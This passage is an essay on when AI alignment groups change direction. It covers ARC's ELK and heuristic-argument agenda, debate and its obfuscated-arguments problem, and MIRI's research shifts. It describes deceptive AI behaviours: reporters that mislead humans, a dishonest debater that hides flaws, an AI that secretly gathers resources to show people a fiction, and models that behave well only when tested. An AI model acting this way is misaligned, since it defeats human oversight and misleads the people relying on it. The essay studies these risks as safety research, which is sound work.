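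One proposed fix is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates this observer now gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

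The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer who checks for all 100 weaknesses. In training, this reporter makes a mistake only if the AI has missed the operator's trick, and then the direct translator makes the same mistake. The training data therefore give no reason to prefer the direct translator. Later the AI finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The thorough observer would miss this attack, so the reporter says the diamond is safe. The fix has failed, and the builder has to try again.

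The report goes through many more rounds. AI assistants could teach people what they are missing, but training such assistants might cost much more than training the AI that runs the vault. Developers could penalise complicated reporters, because translating should be simpler than simulating a whole person. But if the AI's model of the world is big enough, translating it is more complicated. None of the strategies worked in every case the researchers could imagine.

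In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* required each entry to handle every counterexample already published, so that the breaker would have to find a new one. An entrant could therefore win without solving the problem. ARC received 197 proposals in the main round and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of at least $5,000.

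### From latent knowledge to heuristic arguments

In its 2021 report, ARC was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what makes it difficult. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

During 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) came to focus almost entirely on one idea from the report, looking at the reasons behind the AI's predictions. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the vault's AI normally predicts an unchanging picture of the diamond because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but this explanation no longer applies. In what ARC called mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers would find the normal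 explanation for a prediction, then check whether it also covers each new case.

ARC switched to anomaly detection partly because it already considered this its best candidate for solving ELK. It also thought the approach might catch an AI that behaves well in training and later turns against its developers. And it expected better experiments, because current models pose hard problems of anomaly detection but no hard instances of ELK. The switch was not a response to a counterexample showing ELK to be impossible.

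The plan needed a definition of "explanation". Nobody expects to prove from a large network's weights that it will predict a stable diamond, so ARC looked for something weaker, a heuristic argument. An important kind of heuristic argument treats things as independent until someone points out a connection between them. For example, about one in ln n of the numbers near n is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime in about one in (ln n)² cases, which adds up to infinitely many such pairs over all n. Because this argument is not a proof, new information can overturn it. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes n and n + 1, but that prediction fails once someone points out that one number in each pair is even.

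ARC divided its research about equally between defining such arguments, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them automatically. It admitted there was a good chance that finding the arguments would be impossible, but neither this nor the failure of anomaly detection would have ended the agenda. ARC said that the first failure might reveal a difficulty for every approach to ELK, and that after the second it would probably still be interested in the connection between explanations and honest reporting.

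By 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was describing its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, according to its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from ARC that was online by June 2026, presents the matching sampling principle as the central idea. This is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some method can estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as running it on random inputs, when accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights.

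The account illustrates the difference by estimating the average score of the numbers below 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 520 of 1,000 examined numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers resemble these. ARC's kind of estimator starts from the presumption that the scores balance out and are unrelated to each other, then adjusts only for the numbers examined, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Not generalising from observed cases matters for safety because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone tests.

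The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a method of this kind for simple networks with random weights, and it often beats sampling. One of its researchers wrote on ARC's blog that progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen since 2022. Training adds structure to a network, so for trained networks ARC also has to identify that structure and feed it to the estimator. According to the 2026 account, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and "continued failure will be a huge red flag". This warning is the nearest thing to a signpost for the agenda as a whole, but it has no date or threshold.

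By then, ARC had mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, its original reason for wanting explanations. According to the same account, nobody had managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

Critics have questioned whether the rest of the plan can work. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* argues that a heuristic explanation has limited capacity and would have to use some of it to explain a model's scheming, which does not help performance, while ignoring countless other details that do not help performance either. The critic could not see what would lead to the right details being included, but later returned to work at ARC. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* recounts how another critic's view softened after about three months there.

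The worst-case rule still applies to individual ideas. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals only what the program does. Scrambling a network's weights like this would defeat any method that reads only the finished weights, so ARC plans to monitor the network throughout training instead. But the rule did not determine when ARC moved from ELK to explanations, or when it set anomaly detection aside, so those decisions belong under *judged afterwards*.

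### The obfuscated arguments problem

AI safety via debate shows what can happen after a counterexample to a whole approach. Like Ought's factored cognition, debate relies on breaking a hard question into pieces that a person can judge. The debaters explore only one branch of a large argument, and the judge decides the small claim at the end of that branch. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and a colleague proved in 2018 that honest debaters can win this way even if the full argument is too long to read, but their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

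*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. The researchers then let the opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know which branch the debate had taken, so that the copy's answers could reveal inconsistencies.

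They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake. A dishonest debater can construct one as follows:

1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it would support your answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
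3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that your answer follows from it.
4. Defend the subclaim in the same way, and repeat.

After many repetitions, the debater either is defending a true claim or has accumulated enough false assumptions to defend almost any claim. The debater never learns which subclaims are false, so the opponent cannot identify them by studying the debater's reasoning.

Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody knows how to factor. A quick test shows that it has factors but doesn't find them. The dishonest debater says it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without factoring the number. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range, nearly every claim the judge checks will be correct.

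This example would be easy to handle in practice, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and become suspicious. The physics arguments were more troubling. The researchers could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, including ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string. Honest arguments on the same questions were also long, and many of their steps had to be right. Two had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. At the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim for the honest side to win, which is probably too much to expect.

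People who already knew the trick wrote these examples, so they don't show how often an AI would discover it. But they were enough to refute the earlier hope that debate could verify anything supported by a human-understandable argument, however long. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. They turned to ways of trusting what a model has learned from data without an argument for each case. They hadn't said beforehand what finding would lead them to change direction, so this change was also *judged afterwards*.

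### Prover-estimator debate

In 2024, Irving and two colleagues proposed avoiding obfuscation by making the debaters write out the complete argument. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the complete human-readable version can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to exploring a single branch but gave the debaters different jobs. The prover makes an argument. The estimator does not have to find its flaw, only to say how likely each part is to be true. The debate goes like this:

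1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim down into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the claim.
4. The prover gains the difference between the old and new probabilities if she named its direction correctly, and loses it if she got the direction wrong.
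5. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with higher stakes. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's new probability.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can consistently say that the overall claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gains nothing, so hiding the flaw from both sides no longer helps her.

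For an honest prover to win, the main theorem requires the argument to be provable, meaning that she can correctly answer every subclaim in it, and stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 600 studies support it, and 400 do. At least 100 of those 400, or one in four, would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needed all 600 studies to be right, ρ would be 600.

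For an argument with d levels and q subclaims per claim, the theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If a random question has a provable argument with probability at least 1 − γ, and a stable one with probability at least 1 − γ, then an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on a share of at least 1 − 2γ of questions, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness.** For every prover there is an estimator that limits her average reward to P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is the probability that her answer is correct. The estimator's size is of the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question, and each of its steps may consult the prover's own abilities.

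A prover who is right half the time can therefore be limited to about half the reward of one who is always right, plus η. Soundness does not depend on stability, so the protocol is still safe when an argument is unstable, though it may then reject a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, under somewhat stronger conditions, a prover close to the game's equilibrium answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a chosen margin. This result is directly relevant to the claim in Buhl and colleagues' safety case that a system near equilibrium seldom makes mistakes.

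The new protocol helps only if ρ is smaller than q. With four subclaims per claim and six rounds, choosing branches at random would catch a single flaw about once in 4⁶, or 4,096, debates. If a claim needs only three of its four subclaims, and all four are true, ρ is 2 and a useful training signal takes on the order of 2⁶, or 64, debates. If the claim needs all four, ρ is 4 and the protocol loses this advantage. The long honest arguments in the physics debates were largely of this kind, so the new protocol does not help with them.

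The result has other limits. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each claim has to break down into only a few subclaims. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The proof constructs the estimator by a procedure that nobody could run, since each step requires knowing the true answers. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three of the paper's authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

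Debate survived the counterexample because researchers narrowed the claim they made for it. They now claim only that debate can verify long arguments that hold up despite some errors, as scientific evidence often does. Philosophers of science, notably Imre Lakatos, have described research programmes that survive anomalies in similar ways. Narrowing a claim can also be a way to avoid admitting defeat, but here the new condition is precise enough for others to test. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have arguments that meet it.

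### Is the worst case too strict?

A rule that rejects any method with one plausible failure will reject some that would have worked. Christiano's first example is training on human feedback, which companies use to make chatbots helpful. In his story, the AI finds a plan to secretly gather resources and use them to show people a convincing fiction. He did not know whether or when this would happen, but the possibility was enough to rule out human feedback as a worst-case solution. His stories also involve AI systems much tidier than real neural networks.

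ARC's main reply is that a method might work on systems of roughly human ability but fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. Researchers can also test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Christiano accepted that real networks are messier than his examples, but doubted that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning.

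These replies justify using the rule to choose what theorists work on next. They don't show that developers should avoid every approach that fails it, and ARC does not claim this. In its 2021 report, ARC expected that a best guess at a practical approach would use many of the ideas it had rejected, and Christiano wanted experiments to continue in parallel. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

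### When to leave a problem

The rule gives much less guidance on when to give up the search. In the comments on Christiano's post, Rohin Shah asked him how he decided that a failure story was compelling enough to go back to looking for algorithms. Shah had in mind iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help them train more capable AI. Critics had pointed out early on that it might fail at translation if the people involved knew only one of the languages. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it is not. But he said that he had probably had a failure story for iterated amplification almost from the start, and that until mid-2017 he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He wrote that there is no clean line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it.

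A researcher can therefore follow the rule every time and never stop working on the problem. When every algorithm looks doomed, Christiano's method also allows him to re-examine the failure stories or add an assumption that excludes some of them. The closest thing to a stopping point is his second "victory condition", a general account of why alignment could turn out to be impossible. He argued that theoretical problems are surprisingly often either solved or understood well enough to see why they can't be solved. That is encouraging for precisely defined problems, but he called his own problem statement "incredibly imprecise".

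ARC could keep the worst-case method and add a rule for scaling back the agenda. For example, it could name three small trained networks whose structure it expects to explain, and commit to moving half the people on that work elsewhere if it hasn't explained any of the networks within 18 months. The lack of toy examples, a concern ARC raised in its 2026 account, would then count against the agenda by a known date.

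The history of debate is a reason not to make such a rule too final. If everyone had abandoned debate for good in 2020, nobody would have found the prover-estimator protocol. But Barnes and Christiano did not have to stay on the problem for five years, because they published a clear description of what had gone wrong. Irving and others later used it to work out what a new protocol had to overcome.

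## MIRI's changes of direction, 2013 to 2026

A theorist at ARC can learn from a single counterexample that an idea is wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rarely had evidence that sharp, and when it gave up a line of work it mostly cited slow progress and a short deadline. People often run its changes of direction together, so here is the order:

- In 2013, MIRI cut back its public outreach and made mathematical research, soon known as agent foundations, its main work.
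- In 2017, it moved its main effort to new directions that involved much more programming, and kept most of the results private. Agent foundations continued alongside them.
- In December 2020, it announced that the 2017 directions had "largely failed". Agent foundations continued.
- In January 2024, it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.
- At the end of June 2024, the agent foundations team left.

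The failure announced in 2020 was therefore not the failure of agent foundations, which MIRI supported for another three and a half years.

### From outreach to mathematics

MIRI had already reversed direction once before 2013. According to its January 2024 update, its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence meant greater morality. One founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in the risks of AI.

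In April, MIRI (2013) explained why it was turning to mathematics. It argued that more outreach might add little, that groups at Oxford and Cambridge could do outreach with more prestige, and that few people could do good research on strategy. Mathematicians, however, could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft within hours of MIRI posting it. These were mostly reasons to think MIRI could get mathematics done, and they give little evidence about whether the mathematics would make AI safe.

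MIRI planned to run small workshops, at about $5,000 each, to learn how to produce this research before hiring many people. The workshops and MIRI's written descriptions of open problems were meant to find people to hire, interest other researchers, and make progress. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, executive director Luke Muehlhauser counted all three goals as met, although outsiders had done less independent work than he had hoped. He had not set a minimum acceptable level of progress.

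A more basic assumption came up that October, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) later published as a transcript. Yudkowsky thought developers would have to design an AI for safety from the start, and was much more pessimistic about adding safety to a finished system. Muehlhauser said the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and other narrow algorithms, which would look very different from a system designed for safety. Two guests had doubts. Jacob Steinhardt thought the more technical safety work researchers did, the later developers could add safety to a system. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was sceptical that a system with opaque machine-learned parts would necessarily be dangerous.

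If Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were both right, MIRI's work could help only if somebody who cared enough about safety took the slower route and still finished in time. In the terms of assumption-based planning, the assumption that somebody would do so was both load-bearing and vulnerable.

### What agent foundations tried to do

Agent foundations is the attempt to describe mathematically what MIRI calls embedded agency, the situation of an AI that is part of the world it acts in. Such an AI is much smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete model of its surroundings. It may also have to reason about itself, and its parts may pursue conflicting goals. A chess program, by contrast, is separate from the game it plays, so it doesn't have to consider that it might be made of chess pieces or that its opponent might read its code.

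By 2018, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant had divided the problems into four groups: how such an agent can model its world, how it should choose, how it can delegate to another agent, and how to stop its parts from pursuing aims of their own. Delegation is hard because an AI that builds a smarter successor can't predict in detail what the successor will do. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as an understanding of the successor's goals.

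Logical induction, a result from 2016, concerns the first group. In ordinary probability theory, a claim that follows from the axioms has a probability of 1, however hard it is to prove. For example, the definition of π determines whether the digit at some enormous position is a 7, so the theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1. A person with no time to compute the digit would sensibly say 10%.

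A logical inductor is a procedure that gives probabilities to such claims and keeps improving them. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) explained it by analogy with a stock market that nobody can exploit. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. If the procedure kept charging 30 cents for claims that a distant digit of π has a particular value, a trader could sell those shares and make an average of 20 cents on each. The definition rules this out by requiring that no trader with reasonable limits on computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, which can happen long before anybody works out the digits.

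The procedure is far too slow for practical use, and MIRI never meant engineers to run it. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2018 Update* (Soares 2018) that it excited him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. He called this kind of progress "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". To illustrate, he cited Yudkowsky's story of people trying to land on the Moon before they understand Newton's mechanics.

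Mathematicians once talked confusedly about infinity and later learned to discuss it clearly, so deconfusion is a real kind of progress. But it is difficult for researchers to measure their own deconfusion, because they may feel that things are becoming clearer while they are still confused.

In December, MIRI (2017) set out how it thought research like this could lead to a good future, working backwards from the goal. Humanity would first need a technology that could end the period of acute danger. The most likely source was an aligned AGI with only the abilities needed for the job. Building it would require a project with a lead over its rivals, a strong commitment to safety, and developers who understood how each part of their system worked. Leading developers would therefore have to choose designs that were easy to understand and align. MIRI meant its research to help with this step.

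MIRI knew of no project that met its standards. Its theory could have been correct and still useless if leading developers kept building opaque systems.

### The 2017 directions

MIRI (2016) announced in August that it would divide its time between agent foundations and a new agenda on machine learning, led by Jessica Taylor. The new agenda addressed a pessimistic scenario in which AGI would come soon and be built on technology not much more principled than deep learning. It did not last long, and its researchers left for other projects. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) described the problems as important but "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. An outside survey, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, found little sign of the announced change in MIRI's published work.

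In April 2017, MIRI announced a change of direction. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gave shorter expected timelines as the main reason. AI research was attracting more money and talent, and AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without a large conceptual advance. MIRI's researchers disagreed about dates. Their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035, but they thought an earlier arrival moderately more likely than they had a year or two before.

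MIRI never published the technical details of the new work. Soares's 2018 post has the fullest description, and it names three themes:

- a new basis for optimisation, designed from the outset to be transparent, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks
- parts of cognition whose workings people could follow
- experiments on alignment problems deeper than those that anyone had yet put into software

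The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that suits mathematical reasoning about programs. Soares didn't expect the new optimisation methods to be as efficient as ordinary machine learning. Good engineers could contribute to this work, which was a practical advantage over agent foundations, which had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

In the April announcement, MIRI had reasoned that AGI would be more likely to resemble existing machine learning if it came sooner. Soares thought such systems would be too opaque to align in practice, which is a reason to want an alternative. But the alternative would have to be ready before existing methods reached AGI, and MIRI had just concluded that this might happen sooner.

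MIRI had kept some research private before 2017, but it then began to withhold much more, and by late 2018 it was withholding most new results. Soares feared that a good theory of optimisation could also help others build more powerful AI. Researchers had also reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to judge possible recruits, that it would get less scientific feedback, and that donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved support. He still expected the policy to speed up research significantly.

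### Forecasts without consequences

Before 2020, MIRI published several statements that resemble signposts. In April 2017, it planned to reassess that autumn how much work to put into the exploratory research, depending on how the projects were going. The plan set a date for the decision but no threshold.

MIRI also published numerical forecasts. Each spring a researcher predicted how much progress the year's most important result in each area would represent, from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizeable), and MIRI later scored the outcome.

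| Research area | Forecast for 2017 | MIRI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unproved claims and about a world that contains the reasoner | 2 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a smarter successor | 1 | 4 |
| Tolerating mistakes in an AI's design | 1 | 2 |
| Specifying human values | 1 | 1 |

Of MIRI's 15 forecasts from 2015 to 2017, eight matched the later score, four were too low and three were too high. *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) merged some of the areas and warned that the new groupings made MIRI's earlier forecasts look more accurate than they had been.

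But the forecasts were of little use for deciding when to stop. MIRI scored its own work and never said what it would do about a low score. The forecasts also left out research it did not expect to publish soon, including the private work that was becoming its main effort.

Soares's 2018 post suggests that MIRI may have had better tests in private. He wrote that many people there had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress", but he did not name any of those feats. If they had written them down, they would have had signposts. He also reported that nobody involved expected the research to die soon.

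In a December update to donors on the private work (MIRI, 2019), Soares reported "a sense of steady progress", though slower than he had expected. He felt less confused each week. For example, the researchers would notice that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results yet, but expected some "reasonably soon".

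This prediction was more candid than many fundraising appeals, but it had no date and did not describe what an exciting result would be. MIRI was more precise about hiring. In late 2017 it had set out to add about ten research staff in two years, and it had now hired eight, with a ninth about to start. It planned to hire around ten more by the end of 2021, so a year of slower progress than expected did not make it more cautious about expanding.

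### "Largely failed"

A year later, MIRI (2020) announced that the project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed, in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope". Soares did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the theory. They lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was.

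Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others began new experiments. Soares still had some hope for the underlying theory, but he thought a rescue would take time from the search for a better plan. MIRI was also no more optimistic than before about other groups' approaches, so it dropped its main project without having another to move to. It suspended its usual winter fundraiser until its plans were firmer.

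MIRI continued its agent foundations research, including Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

### Policy before research

In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained the next change, which MIRI had already been making for about a year. The main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Communications would support this aim, and research would continue at a lower priority.

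The reasons were partly technical and partly political. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than the staff had expected, and made it more plausible to them that developers could build dangerous AGI with few further algorithmic advances. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. MIRI also had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. The public and policymakers, however, had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

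MIRI did not expect its new plan to succeed. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. A group that reasons this way can drop an agenda because another option has started to look better, even if it has learned nothing bad about the first.

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. As AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this work yielding significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent, separately funded group under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding on a complete separation. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

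### Too slow, or wrong?

MIRI seldom named the assumptions that had failed, so the ones in this table are reconstructions from its stated reasons.

| Change | Assumption that failed | What MIRI observed | Does this count against the research ideas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | More outreach by MIRI would be worth the effort | Other groups were doing it, and a first workshop had gone well | No |
| 2017 | AGI was probably further off | AlphaGo, and more money and talent in AI | No |
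| 2020 | The new directions would give strong results in time | Few concrete results after almost four years | Somewhat, but outsiders can't tell how much |
| January 2024 | A technical solution was a better hope than a political one | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, slow alignment research, receptive policymakers | Slightly |
| June 2024 | Agent foundations would give significant results in time | Rapid progress in AI | Slightly |

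As with Redwood's missed target, slow progress is weak evidence against a theory if a correct theory would probably have been slow too. Suppose an observer in 2017 gave MIRI's private approach a 50% chance of being sound. If a sound approach had an 80% chance of producing little in four years, and an unsound one a 95% chance, that result would lower the observer's estimate only to about 46% (0.4 / 0.875). These numbers are invented, but Soares's uncertainty about the cause suggests that the evidence against MIRI's approach was similarly weak.

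The same four years can still be a good reason to stop. If an approach needs 20 years of work and AGI is 10 years away, the group should work on something else, even if it is certain that the theory is right.

Evidence that a theory is wrong still holds later, but a group that stopped for lack of time has reason to start again if it gets more time or the work becomes faster. MIRI's leaders combined both kinds of evidence in 2024 when they called the work too slow, because the time a problem needs depends on how hard it is. Soares and Yudkowsky thought alignment so hard that people should find ways to make themselves smarter before attempting it, and that an extra decade alone would not be enough.

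### Objections from inside and outside

Lisa Thiergart added a dissenting note to the January 2024 update. She agreed that MIRI could help with communications and policy in the short term, but thought its greater advantage after that was in research. She wanted MIRI to do technical work that regulators could use, such as studying how to base safety standards on sound measurements, and thought it could draw on its experience with agent foundations to contribute theoretical frameworks. She also expected more from persuading scientific advisers and decision-makers in AI companies than from new regulation within one to three years. She did not dispute that time was short.

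Abram Demski, a member of the agent foundations team, wrote about its end in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He said the decision process, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. A little over a month after losing his job, he had not found funding, but he intended to continue much the same research, above all on when one intelligent system can trust another.

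Soares had argued for secrecy partly because he expected it to speed up research, but Demski's impression was that it slowed research down significantly, because secret work lacks the feedback that public work gets. Staff had always had the idea that if they came up with something good enough, "something would happen", though it was unclear to him what. Demski acknowledged that others at MIRI disagreed. If he is right, MIRI's secrecy partly caused the slow progress it gave as its reason for stopping, which makes that slow progress weaker evidence against the ideas.

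In the comments on the June newsletter, one reader raised a different objection, based on MIRI's own strategy. The reader argued that a pause in AI development is valuable because people can use the extra time, so MIRI should want to support research on problems that somebody will have to solve. MIRI's policy work is useful mainly if a pause happens, and in that case agent foundations researchers would have the time they otherwise lack. Even if smarter people took over the problem later, as Soares and Yudkowsky hoped, they would benefit from earlier work.

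A MIRI employee replied that the organisation still supported some alignment research and was open to projects that would be valuable only after a pause, but that its leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular". The decision therefore depended on a judgement about the research as well as on timing, but the employee did not explain that judgement in the reply.

MIRI could also answer that money is better spent now on making a pause more likely than on theory, which can be done once the pause begins. This is reasonable if the theorists are still available then. But a field this small may not survive a gap of several years, and new researchers would take a long time to train.

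Another reader had drafted an open letter against the separation but changed their mind after talking to the team, concluding that the researchers would be better off raising money and setting their own agenda than working for an organisation that had no hope for their work.

### The team at Resolution

Two years later, several of them came together in a new organization. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus were launching a nonprofit called Sequent. They soon renamed it Resolution. Its leaders include Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on debate since 2018. Resolution intends to pursue many theoretical and experimental approaches at once, any of which could fail, and to use AI heavily to speed them up. It hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million and later announced a $160 million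 grant from the funder Coefficient Giving.

Three of the five members of Resolution's agent foundations team, Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, had worked at MIRI. The other two are Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. The team is working on what concepts are, on trust between agents, and on better foundations for game theory. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen wrote that this work, like most AI safety work, is "unlikely to be very useful" if superintelligence comes soon. He thinks efforts to delay or stop the race towards superintelligence are generally more important than technical research.

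Gillen and MIRI therefore largely agree about how much time is available and what matters most. They disagree about whether a few people should keep adding to the theory in case there turns out to be more time.

AI might also shorten the time the theory needs. Resolution's founders point to the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025, and to the AI disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. If such systems could do 20 years of theoretical work in two, MIRI's main reason for dropping agent foundations would be much weaker. But the founders add that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models still lack the judgement of the best researchers. Much of the work in agent foundations is looking for the right definitions, so AI may speed it up less than other fields. Gillen isn't sure how much AI will help,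 but thinks it is worth trying.

Resolution has said it would try to raise at least ten times as much money if it could show that it was successfully exploring many lines of research in parallel. Its launch announcement gives no condition for dropping any of those lines.

### What MIRI's own account can show

Almost everything known about these changes comes from MIRI or from people who worked there. The posts are dated, so readers can compare what MIRI expected with what it reported later and see the contrast between "steady progress" in 2019 and failure in 2020. Spending and staff numbers are also fairly reliable. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and it spent the most in 2020, the year it gave up on its main project.

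An official explanation is less reliable as a record of why people decided something. In the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser said that his reasons for turning to technical research differed somewhat from Yudkowsky's. He partly wanted to attract exceptionally able people who would then also think about strategy, and he expected certain strategic insights to come only from technical work. Soares noted that he wrote only some of the 2018 post published under his name, and that its ideas came from many colleagues. A text produced this way contains the reasons a group could agree to publish. MIRI also had an incentive to sound hopeful, because it wanted the 2018 post to attract engineers and the 2019 post to attract donations.

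Secrecy makes the problem much worse. In 2016, a funder had twelve anonymous reviewers assess MIRI's recent papers, and Soares (2016) replied to them in public. MIRI also published predictions he had made about how the review would go. Nobody outside MIRI could review the 2017 directions this way. MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was unrepresentative, so reviewing its published papers would not be a substitute. Outsiders can't tell whether the private project produced nothing, or produced something valuable that fell short of very high standards. They also can't weigh Soares's three possible causes against each other without knowing what his team tried. Readers of the June 2024 newsletter asked for a post-mortem on agent foundations and on the 2013 decision to do technical research.

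On the public record, all of these changes belong under *judged afterwards*. The forecasts come close to *test set in advance*, but MIRI did not tie them to any decision, and they did not cover the main project. The label is least certain for 2020, because the "short-term feats" Soares mentioned may have been written down somewhere.

A secretive group could settle that kind of doubt without revealing its research. In 2018, MIRI could have written down the results it hoped for by the end of 2020 and what it would do if they did not arrive, then published only a cryptographic fingerprint of the document. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text. It reveals nothing about the contents, but changing the text would change the code. When the project ended, MIRI could have released the document, or shown it to a few trusted outsiders, and proved that it had set its conditions two years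 earlier.

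## Warning signs published before the results

MIRI attached no decision to its forecasts and kept its other tests private. Some groups have published warning signs or targets before they had the results, so outsiders can compare the two. In 2023, Anthropic described how its work would change if alignment turned out to be easy or impossible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target for interpretability in April 2025. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere asked developers to track whether models' written reasoning stays informative. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built decision points into a safety programme by funding it in phases.

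To show clearly that an assumption is failing, a signpost usually needs a measure, a threshold and somebody to read it.

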